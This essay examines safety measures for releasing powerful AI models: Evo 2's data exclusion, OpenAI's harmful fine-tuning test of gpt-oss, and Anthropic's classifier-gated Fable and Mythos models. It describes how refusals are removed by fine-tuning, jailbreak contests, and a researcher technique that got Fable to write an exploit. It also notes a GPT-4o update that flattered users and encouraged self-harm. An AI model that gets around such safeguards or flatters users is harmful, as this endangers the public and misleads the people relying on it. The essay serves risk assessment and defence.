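Evo 2 is a DNA model built by researchers at the Arc Institute in California, Stanford University, the chipmaker NVIDIA and elsewhere. It learned to predict the next letter in about nine trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Researchers can use these predictions to assess mutations. If the model rates a mutated gene as very unlikely, the mutation has probably damaged something that evolution tends to preserve. Evo 2 can help classify variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and can also generate new DNA.

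A model that could do the same for human viruses might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, therefore excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. In an interview with Stanford University (2025), one of the developers said they wanted to stop people from using Evo 2 to create new or more dangerous diseases. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

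The team had already made this exclusion for the first Evo model. After its release, outside experts warned that an open model could lead to accidents or misuse, and Brixi and colleagues worked with them on Evo 2. Jaspreet Pannu, one of the model's developers, later helped write proposals for broader controls on biological data.

The team had to act before training because it wanted to publish the weights, the code and the training data. Once people have downloaded Evo 2, its developers cannot control how they use it, but every copy has the same gap in what it learned.

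Leaving out data lowers a capability because the model isn't trained in that area. It can still generalise from other organisms, but probably does so poorly for viruses, which evolve quickly and have enormously varied sequences. Brixi and colleagues also excluded a very broad group, which removes much more than deleting a few known poisons from a chemical dataset would. They could do so because Evo 2 can interpret a human gene without data on animal viruses, whereas MegaSyn can't design a safe drug without recognising toxicity.

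### Effects and costs of the exclusion

Brixi and colleagues tested the exclusion in three ways. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the next letter in the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its ratings of mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the altered proteins worked in experiments. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were essentially random. The last test is particularly useful because it resembles what a malicious user might attempt, whereas poor prediction is only an indirect sign of safety.

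None of these tests compares Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model whose training data included the viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison with smaller models trained on proteins. They trained some models on all the data and others without viral proteins, then measured how well each ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

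As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without viruses, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much (plausibly between 13% and 60%). On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. The filtering therefore removed much of the benefit of size for viral proteins and almost none of it elsewhere.

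The average also hides large differences between viruses. Most of the loss came from one viral family, and for some other families the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A developer who reports a single average could therefore miss a dangerous ability that the filter barely affected.

Maiwald and colleagues report that later work gave Evo 2 some of the missing capability and restored nearly all of it in the protein models. Brixi and colleagues had cautioned that this could happen. The exclusion still stops someone who simply downloads the model and tries to use it on a human virus, but it is not a reliable barrier against a skilled team. An evaluation done only at release would overstate the protection the exclusion gives.

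Evo 2 is of little use to people who study the excluded viruses for good reasons, such as a vaccine researcher who wants to know which mutations matter in a new strain, or a plant scientist who wants to protect a crop from a virus that cannot infect people. The team's stated concern was human disease, so excluding plant viruses went further than that concern strictly required. A narrower exclusion would have kept more good uses, but it might also have given less protection, because a model can learn about one virus from its relatives.

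When Brixi and colleagues discuss the exclusion, they report how much it weakened the model but not how much virologists lost. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, by the developers of the virology model LucaVirus, argues that biosafety concerns and technical problems have limited the use of models such as Evo in virology. It also describes a growing gap between the number of viruses researchers discover and what anyone knows about them, which such models could help close.

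Some teams have kept viral data in their training sets and argued that the risk is low. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model for studying viruses, reports that only 0.2% of its training viruses infect humans and 1% infect mammals. The small share is reassuring, but weaker evidence than a test of what the model can do. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data do include human pathogens. It argues that they are safe because they analyse existing sequences and are not designed to write new ones. That reduces one danger, but the models Maiwald and colleagues tested do not write whole sequences either, and they can still predict the effects of mutations, one of the abilities that worry biosecurity researchers.

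Keeping bacteriophages in the data preserved some good uses, since these viruses can kill harmful bacteria, but it did not settle the debate over misuse. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times in August that Arc Institute scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses, which raised hopes for medicine as well as fears of misuse. Hanke and colleagues note that AI-assisted bacteriophage design has raised concern about similar work on small viruses that could cause a pandemic. Even if one developer leaves such viruses out of a model's data, other groups can include them.

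### Proposals to control biological data

One team's decision to exclude data does not bind other teams, so some researchers want to control access to the most sensitive data. In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace the idea to a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after the meeting.

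Crook and Pannu (2026) propose sorting data about pathogens into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with higher levels and stricter controls for data that could contribute more to a dangerous capability. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) brought the proposal to a wider audience in *Science*. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposal's supporters want most biological data to stay open and would protect only the narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse. They compare this with how researchers already handle sensitive health records.

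Deciding what belongs in that band requires judging which capabilities matter most. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) recommends that developers concentrate on capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and test for them before deployment. Under that standard, a dataset about a mild plant disease would usually stay open, even if someone could imagine a harmful use for it.

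Chemists have considered a similar approach. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* argues that machine learning is making chemistry's dual-use risks more urgent, because anyone with a computer and basic coding skills can now use the tools. The MegaSyn experiment suggests that such censorship would be difficult, because toxicity data help keep medicines safe and the software rediscovered known weapons that were not in its training data.

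Biologists' most practical objection concerns speed. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, praises the five-level proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Brackmann and colleagues report that companies could start work on vaccines shortly after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence, and that a Swiss laboratory had a reconstructed virus to study 33 days after the data appeared in a public database. If each laboratory had needed two weeks to get approval, the work could have started two weeks later.

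A system could reduce this drawback by approving trusted laboratories in advance and releasing data quickly in an emergency. It could also treat a basic genome sequence differently from detailed measurements of how mutations change a virus. But officials would have to make these decisions when they knew least about the new disease. Laboratories outside the approved group, perhaps in the country with the first outbreak, might still have to wait.

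Political priorities may also work against restrictions. Axios contrasts the proposal with the White House's Genesis Mission, a programme announced in late 2025 to train AI on very large scientific datasets and speed up research. The two are compatible if the proposal restricts only a narrow band of data, but an agency under pressure to produce results has little reason to keep valuable data out of a model.

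Controls on shared data would also miss some developers. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, points out that companies and governments may hold private datasets that outsiders cannot examine, which makes it hard to know what their models can do. No one can take back data that others have already copied, either. The controls would therefore be most useful for new experimental results that no laboratory has yet put online.

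## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before releasing weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Evo 2's developers had tried to limit misuse by leaving data out before training. OpenAI also removed some hazardous biology from the training text, but the main evidence it offered for the release was an experiment in which its staff trained the larger model towards harmful uses and measured how capable it became.

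### What changes once the weights are public

A company can replace a model that runs on its own servers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

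Users can also remove the safeguards. With Stable Diffusion, they could disable a filter. A language model learns to refuse during training, but fine-tuning can undo this. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences against such fine-tuning have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that held for thousands of steps.

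Most people who misuse a model don't need this skill themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download and run.

A test of the model as released is therefore a poor measure of the worst case. On a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss-120b scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's harmful training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

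### OpenAI as the attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and more than a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. They then tried to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in breaking into computers. They did not release either version.

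The researchers wanted to know how dangerous these versions were in absolute terms, and how much the versions added to what people could already use. For the first question, they used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below that level, so they used o3 as a reference point. For the second, they compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

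| Ability | Result for gpt-oss-120b after harmful training |
|---|---|
| Answering long questions about biological threats | Above the experts' score, and about level with the three open models |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point above o3, and about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert and o3, and slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
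| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Below o3 and a strong expert, but above all three open models |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Three points below o3 |
| Attacking a simulated computer network | No success without hints, as with every model in the test |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

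In biology, this conclusion depends heavily on the altered model being poor at working out why an experiment had failed, even though it had extensive knowledge. That weakness is a real obstacle for a novice in a laboratory, but it offers only limited reassurance, because a later model would remove the obstacle by improving at troubleshooting alone.

The harmful training had little effect on hacking performance. The original model had not refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

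OpenAI's data filtering also had no visible effect. The company had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it removes an entire scientific field, which is closer to what Evo 2's developers did.

### An uneven comparison

Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model, gpt-oss, the harmful training. This makes the comparison stricter on gpt-oss, because an attacker could have improved the other open models too. But for the same reason, the study underestimates what people could already do with open models, and therefore the total risk.

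The models available for comparison also changed during the study. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites these newer models as evidence that gpt-oss does not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, before they were released, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

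### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and reported more clearly whether a model had failed or refused.

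One recommendation that OpenAI rejected concerned an attacker who uses a closed model for most of a task and an open one only for the questions the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that its tests would reveal little about this, because they mostly consist of harmless stand-in questions that closed models already answer. That is a fair reason not to run the comparison, but it leaves a gap in the evidence, because an open model could help such an attacker even if it is weaker than o3.

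METR (2025) explains that it did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, that OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and that nobody asked METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also didn't assess what might happen if a richer organisation, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model extensively and published the result.

METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on laboratory procedures, seemed especially important. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally beforehand, but did not reveal them. Outsiders could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the model's abilities, but not how it had set the threshold for High.

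### Marginal risk in six steps

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is an estimate of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure it against closed models or older technology such as web search, and propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
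3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

OpenAI's list of possible misuses for GPT-2 in February 2019 covered only part of the first step. It included spam but not how much spam people already sent, what it cost to send or how much of it filters caught. Without that baseline, readers could agree that GPT-2 could write spam and still disagree about whether it mattered. Under the second and third steps, OpenAI would have had to find out whether spammers were limited by their writing. If filters blocked most messages based on the sender, better writing would have helped spammers little.

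The six steps can also distinguish cases that look alike. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk for tools that search software for flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found a considerable risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and a model that runs on a phone is practically impossible to withdraw. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked against the framework were incomplete.

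OpenAI's study of gpt-oss handles threat actors, evidence and uncertainty much better than its 2019 list did. It is weak on defences, because Wallace and colleagues estimated marginal risk from test scores alone. The framework also does not settle whether to publish, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because it has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits. OpenAI mentioned that gpt-oss came close to o3 on health questions and could help where cost and privacy matter, but a benchmark score does not show how many patients would benefit.

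### Ten acceptable releases

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. Suppose 10% of attempts at some attack succeed today, and developers accept a new open model if it adds no more than 5 percentage points to the success rate that the best existing open model allows. If ten models come out in turn and each adds 5 points, all ten pass, but the success rate rises from 10% to 60%, a total increase that nobody ever decided was acceptable.

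| Rule | Models that pass | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 points above the previous model | All ten | 60% |
| At most 15 points above the original 10% | The first three | 25% |
| Never above 30% | The first four | 30% |

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this gradual acceptance of more dangerous models the "boiling frog" effect, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a slippery slope. Imprecise measurement makes the problem worse. Some of the gpt-oss results had margins of error of several percentage points, so a developer might miss a real increase of 5 points.

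The objection depends on each model being more dangerous than the last. If ten developers published equally capable models, the first would add 5 points and the rest almost nothing. Accumulation is therefore a concern mainly when open models improve quickly, as they have since 2023. Wallace and colleagues accepted the objection in their paper and recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

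One reply is to keep the baseline fixed, as in the table's second rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build a fixed baseline. Analysts use past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the risk of an attack if nobody used language models, then estimate how much the models add.

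An absolute limit, like the table's third rule, does not depend on the starting point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from a language model with comparable confidence, so developers set limits on abilities instead. OpenAI's High level is such a limit. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models, so gpt-oss had both an absolute and a marginal test, which is a good answer to the objection in principle. But the thresholds are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they change between models.

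Fixed rules could also handicap a developer whose competitors accept weaker safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This concern is close to the familiar argument that someone else will publish the model anyway. It is sensible to report both marginal risk, which shows what one company's restraint would achieve, and total risk, which shows when governments and defenders have to act because no single company can bring the risk back down.

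### Open weights in late 2026

The best open models are now close behind the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had put the gap at about four months in September. When a company keeps a new ability behind a controlled interface, defenders may therefore have only a few months before something similar is free to download.

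These figures also suggest that the gpt-oss result may not remain reassuring for long. OpenAI had already treated one closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. An open model that is 93 days behind in December 2026 matches the general ability of closed models from about September 2026, more than a year after ChatGPT Agent. General scores don't measure skill in biology, and a developer may have filtered its data thoroughly. Even so, repeating OpenAI's experiment on today's best open models could easily produce a less reassuring result.

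Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had published the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release weights. Researchers agree more on how to test the models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include malicious fine-tuning.

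The most detailed commitment from a Chinese developer is a November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. They treat harmful fine-tuning as a necessary test and set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They sort models into those a developer can publish in full, those that need restricted or staged access, and those it should hold back. They also ask developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases has become a large one, which directly addresses the objection about accumulation.

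Z.AI had already staged the release of GLM-5.3 that year because of the model's dual-use risks. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave wider access through an interface, and finally it released the weights. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Z.AI could watch people use the full model before giving up control of it. The framework describes the order of these steps but gives no test scores, so its account is weaker evidence about misuse than OpenAI's study.

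Governments have most control before publication. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety tests for all models, wherever they come from. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. American licensing rules could face a constitutional challenge because it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) finds that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Its decision matters abroad because an American testing rule cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing weights online.

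Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The largest open models need a lot of computing power, so a government could regulate the cloud companies that rent it out, though this would not affect someone running gpt-oss-20b on a laptop. Websites that host models can take down versions altered for abuse, which makes them harder to find but doesn't remove private copies. A government could also target the attack itself by requiring companies that make DNA to check what their customers order, which can stop a dangerous order whichever model helped to design it.

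## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: one model, different access for different users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic kept the model's weights private and gave selected organisations access through a controlled interface, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June it began selling a successor in two versions, one with strict safeguards for everyone and another with fewer safeguards for approved users.

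### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports these results:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software (CyberGym) | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Full control of fully patched programs, out of about 1,000 open-source projects | 1 | 10 |

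Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a clear but not alarming improvement. Its Firefox result was more worrying because that test measures whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, which Opus 4.6 had done only twice in several hundred attempts. A developer who ran only CyberGym could have missed the change that mattered most for misuse.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement, also reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in software in everyday use, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software's developers had not known about these flaws, and the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated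 tests had run five million times.

The maintainers had patched both flaws by the time of the announcement. Anthropic kept the details of many others secret until someone could fix them. For each of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match. Outsiders could therefore confirm later what Anthropic had known in April, but could not check the total at the time.

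These results show what the model can do, but not how much more a particular criminal group could do with it. That limitation matters less than it did for GPT-2, because a working exploit is a large part of an attack, while a fluent paragraph is only a small part of an influence operation.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's access programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source software. In June it added 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

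Software flaws suit this approach because patches are easy to spread, which is one of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. People who will never have access to Mythos Preview still benefit when a browser maker uses it to repair their browser. A small company that runs its own custom software benefits much less, because no Glasswing partner will examine that software.

A model can also find flaws faster than people can repair them. The Decoder cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl and spends hours a day on AI-generated reports of flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a patch and use it against anyone who has not installed the patch. The company expected that defending the world's systems might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months.

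### The comparison with GPT-2

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Four short forecasts and one demonstration | Test scores and thousands of reported flaws, some already patched |
| Kind of harm | Fake news, spam, impersonation and abuse | Break-ins that could disrupt hospitals, banks or power grids |
| Possible defence | Unreliable detectors and more suspicious readers | Patches that remove a flaw once people install them |
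| Replication | Comparable public models within about four to seven months | Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long |
| First outside users | Four research groups | About 50 organisations that could repair software |

Anthropic had a better case than OpenAI on the first three counts. The most important difference is probably the opportunity for defence, because Glasswing's partners could use the delay to repair software, while OpenAI's partners could only study GPT-2.

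The weakest part of the case for withholding Mythos Preview, as it was for GPT-2, is that others could replicate the model. Open-weight models are now so close behind closed ones that the best may already match Mythos Preview's general ability, though not necessarily its skill at hacking. Defenders would be unwise to count on a head start of much more than a year.

Some people had dismissed the GPT-2 delay as a publicity stunt, and Mythos Preview raised the same suspicion. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, called such announcements "a great way to build buzz around a new model" but expected that the caution was warranted this time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) wrote that limiting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". He also wanted OpenAI to take part because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws.

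Other outsiders supported the general concern but hadn't assessed this model. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of Linux, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or low quality for months, then suddenly changed. He and Stenberg were both talking about AI tools in general, so their remarks make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm it. The patched flaws are better evidence against the charge of pure marketing, because the maintainers had to repair real software. Even if the decision was sound, Anthropic could still have gained publicity from it.

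Jack Clark headed OpenAI's policy team during the staged release of GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, so at least one senior person at Anthropic had been through a staged release before Mythos. This doesn't prove that the GPT-2 release led to the Mythos decision.

### The same model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price.

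This is a more selective form of structured access than OpenAI used for GPT-3. A novelist or an accountant could use Fable with almost no interruption, while a security team at a Glasswing partner could use the abilities that Fable's safeguards blocked.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead and Fable notifies the user of the switch. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's description of Opus 4.8 as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" at cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, so it won't necessarily answer a criminal's request.

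The rule on distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. A rival could use distillation to copy some of Fable's abilities into a model without safeguards, which creates a risk of misuse. But Anthropic would object to a cheap competitor even if it were safe.

Fable's block on biology was much broader than its block on cybersecurity. In one test, Anthropic had models predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Fable therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admitted that this block was broader than it wanted.

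Evo 2's developers had dealt with a similar risk by leaving viruses out of the training data, which weakened the model for everyone. Anthropic can restore the blocked abilities to researchers it trusts, and planned to start with a small number of them. But Fable still has those abilities, so the protection depends on the classifiers working.

Before the launch, outsiders tried to get around these safeguards (jailbreaking). More than 1,000 hours in a paid contest produced no universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model respond as if it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought preventing all jailbreaks was probably impossible and wanted to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. To help detect them, it now keeps business customers' data from these models for 30 days.

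### How Fable sorts security requests

Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request.

| Category | Examples | Fable's intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging a power or water system | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block |
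| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, studying past attacks | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited category includes some tasks that defenders also perform, such as practising evading security software to see whether an intruder could. Anthropic prohibits these tasks because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. It makes this offence-defence judgement for each type of request, whereas OpenAI in 2019 had to make one judgement about the whole of GPT-2.

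The text of a high-risk request often doesn't show whether the request is legitimate. A bank's own testers and a gang of thieves may both ask for help breaking into the bank's network, but only the testers have the bank's permission. Fable cannot check for that permission, so it blocks both requests.

How far Fable may go in finding software flaws depends on marginal risk. If many available models could find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to find it too, so that someone can repair it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before then would have given attackers something new, but every scanner now detects it. Like other tests of marginal risk, however, this rule would let Fable do more whenever competitors released stronger models with weaker safeguards.

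The cybersecurity classifiers cover phishing that delivers malicious software but not ordinary fraud and scams, which other safeguards may cover. Most of the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019 would therefore fall outside the system that decides whether a user gets Fable's full abilities in security work.

### False alarms

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of those switches could still be false alarms, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sessions trigger a switch and 5 of the 1,000 involve a malicious user. Even if the classifiers catch all five, the other 45 switches, or 90%, affect people who have done nothing wrong.

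The average also doesn't show how unevenly the classifiers affect users. Someone who uses Fable to edit letters may never notice them, while a biologist or a security engineer may trigger them every day. The users who lose most are often those who could do the most good with the model. Anthropic's protein designers, for instance, used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

Many false alarms are deliberate, because Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers are more likely to catch a harmful request that is slightly disguised. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. It accepted that this would frustrate users in order to release the model's other abilities widely.

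Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes each mistaken block less disruptive. A student whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets a competent answer, but a professional who chose Fable because Opus 4.8 could not do the job benefits much less from this fallback.

### OpenAI's partial answers and restricted models

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle dual-use requests. It had previously trained them to either answer or refuse, depending on whether the request seemed harmful. For GPT-5 it introduced "safe completion", in which the model learns to give the most helpful answer it can without including dangerous details. OpenAI bases this training more on the content of the answer than on the user's apparent intent.

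Suppose someone asks how intruders get past a certain kind of login page. The person may own such a page or want to attack one. With safe completion, the model doesn't have to guess which, because it can explain the general weakness and how to repair it while leaving out the steps of a working attack.

Both companies therefore give less than a full answer. OpenAI limits how much detail a strong model gives, while Anthropic passes the question to a weaker model. OpenAI's approach is probably better for a website owner who needs only an explanation. Neither approach helps a professional tester who needs the dangerous details. A patient attacker may also try to collect those details through a series of harmless-looking questions.

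On 30 April, OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI had previously criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter. A competitor's decision to do much the same after first objecting is some evidence that the restrictions were more than marketing, although OpenAI may also have liked the publicity.

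### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable's public release, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

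The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. When Anthropic repeated the tasks, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

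On that evidence, the marginal risk was close to zero, and withdrawing the model from everyone was disproportionate. The government could reasonably have worried that the same trick would work on more dangerous requests, but it did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in restoring access to the model. The company reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

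Anthropic accepted government intervention in principle. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that governments should have this power, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. It warned that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

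The company trained another classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned with the new classifier the next day, after legitimate users had been without access for almost three weeks.

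Anthropic could shut down Fable on the day the order arrived because it had kept the weights. This also means that a government can end everyone's access by sending Anthropic one letter.

### Government access before release

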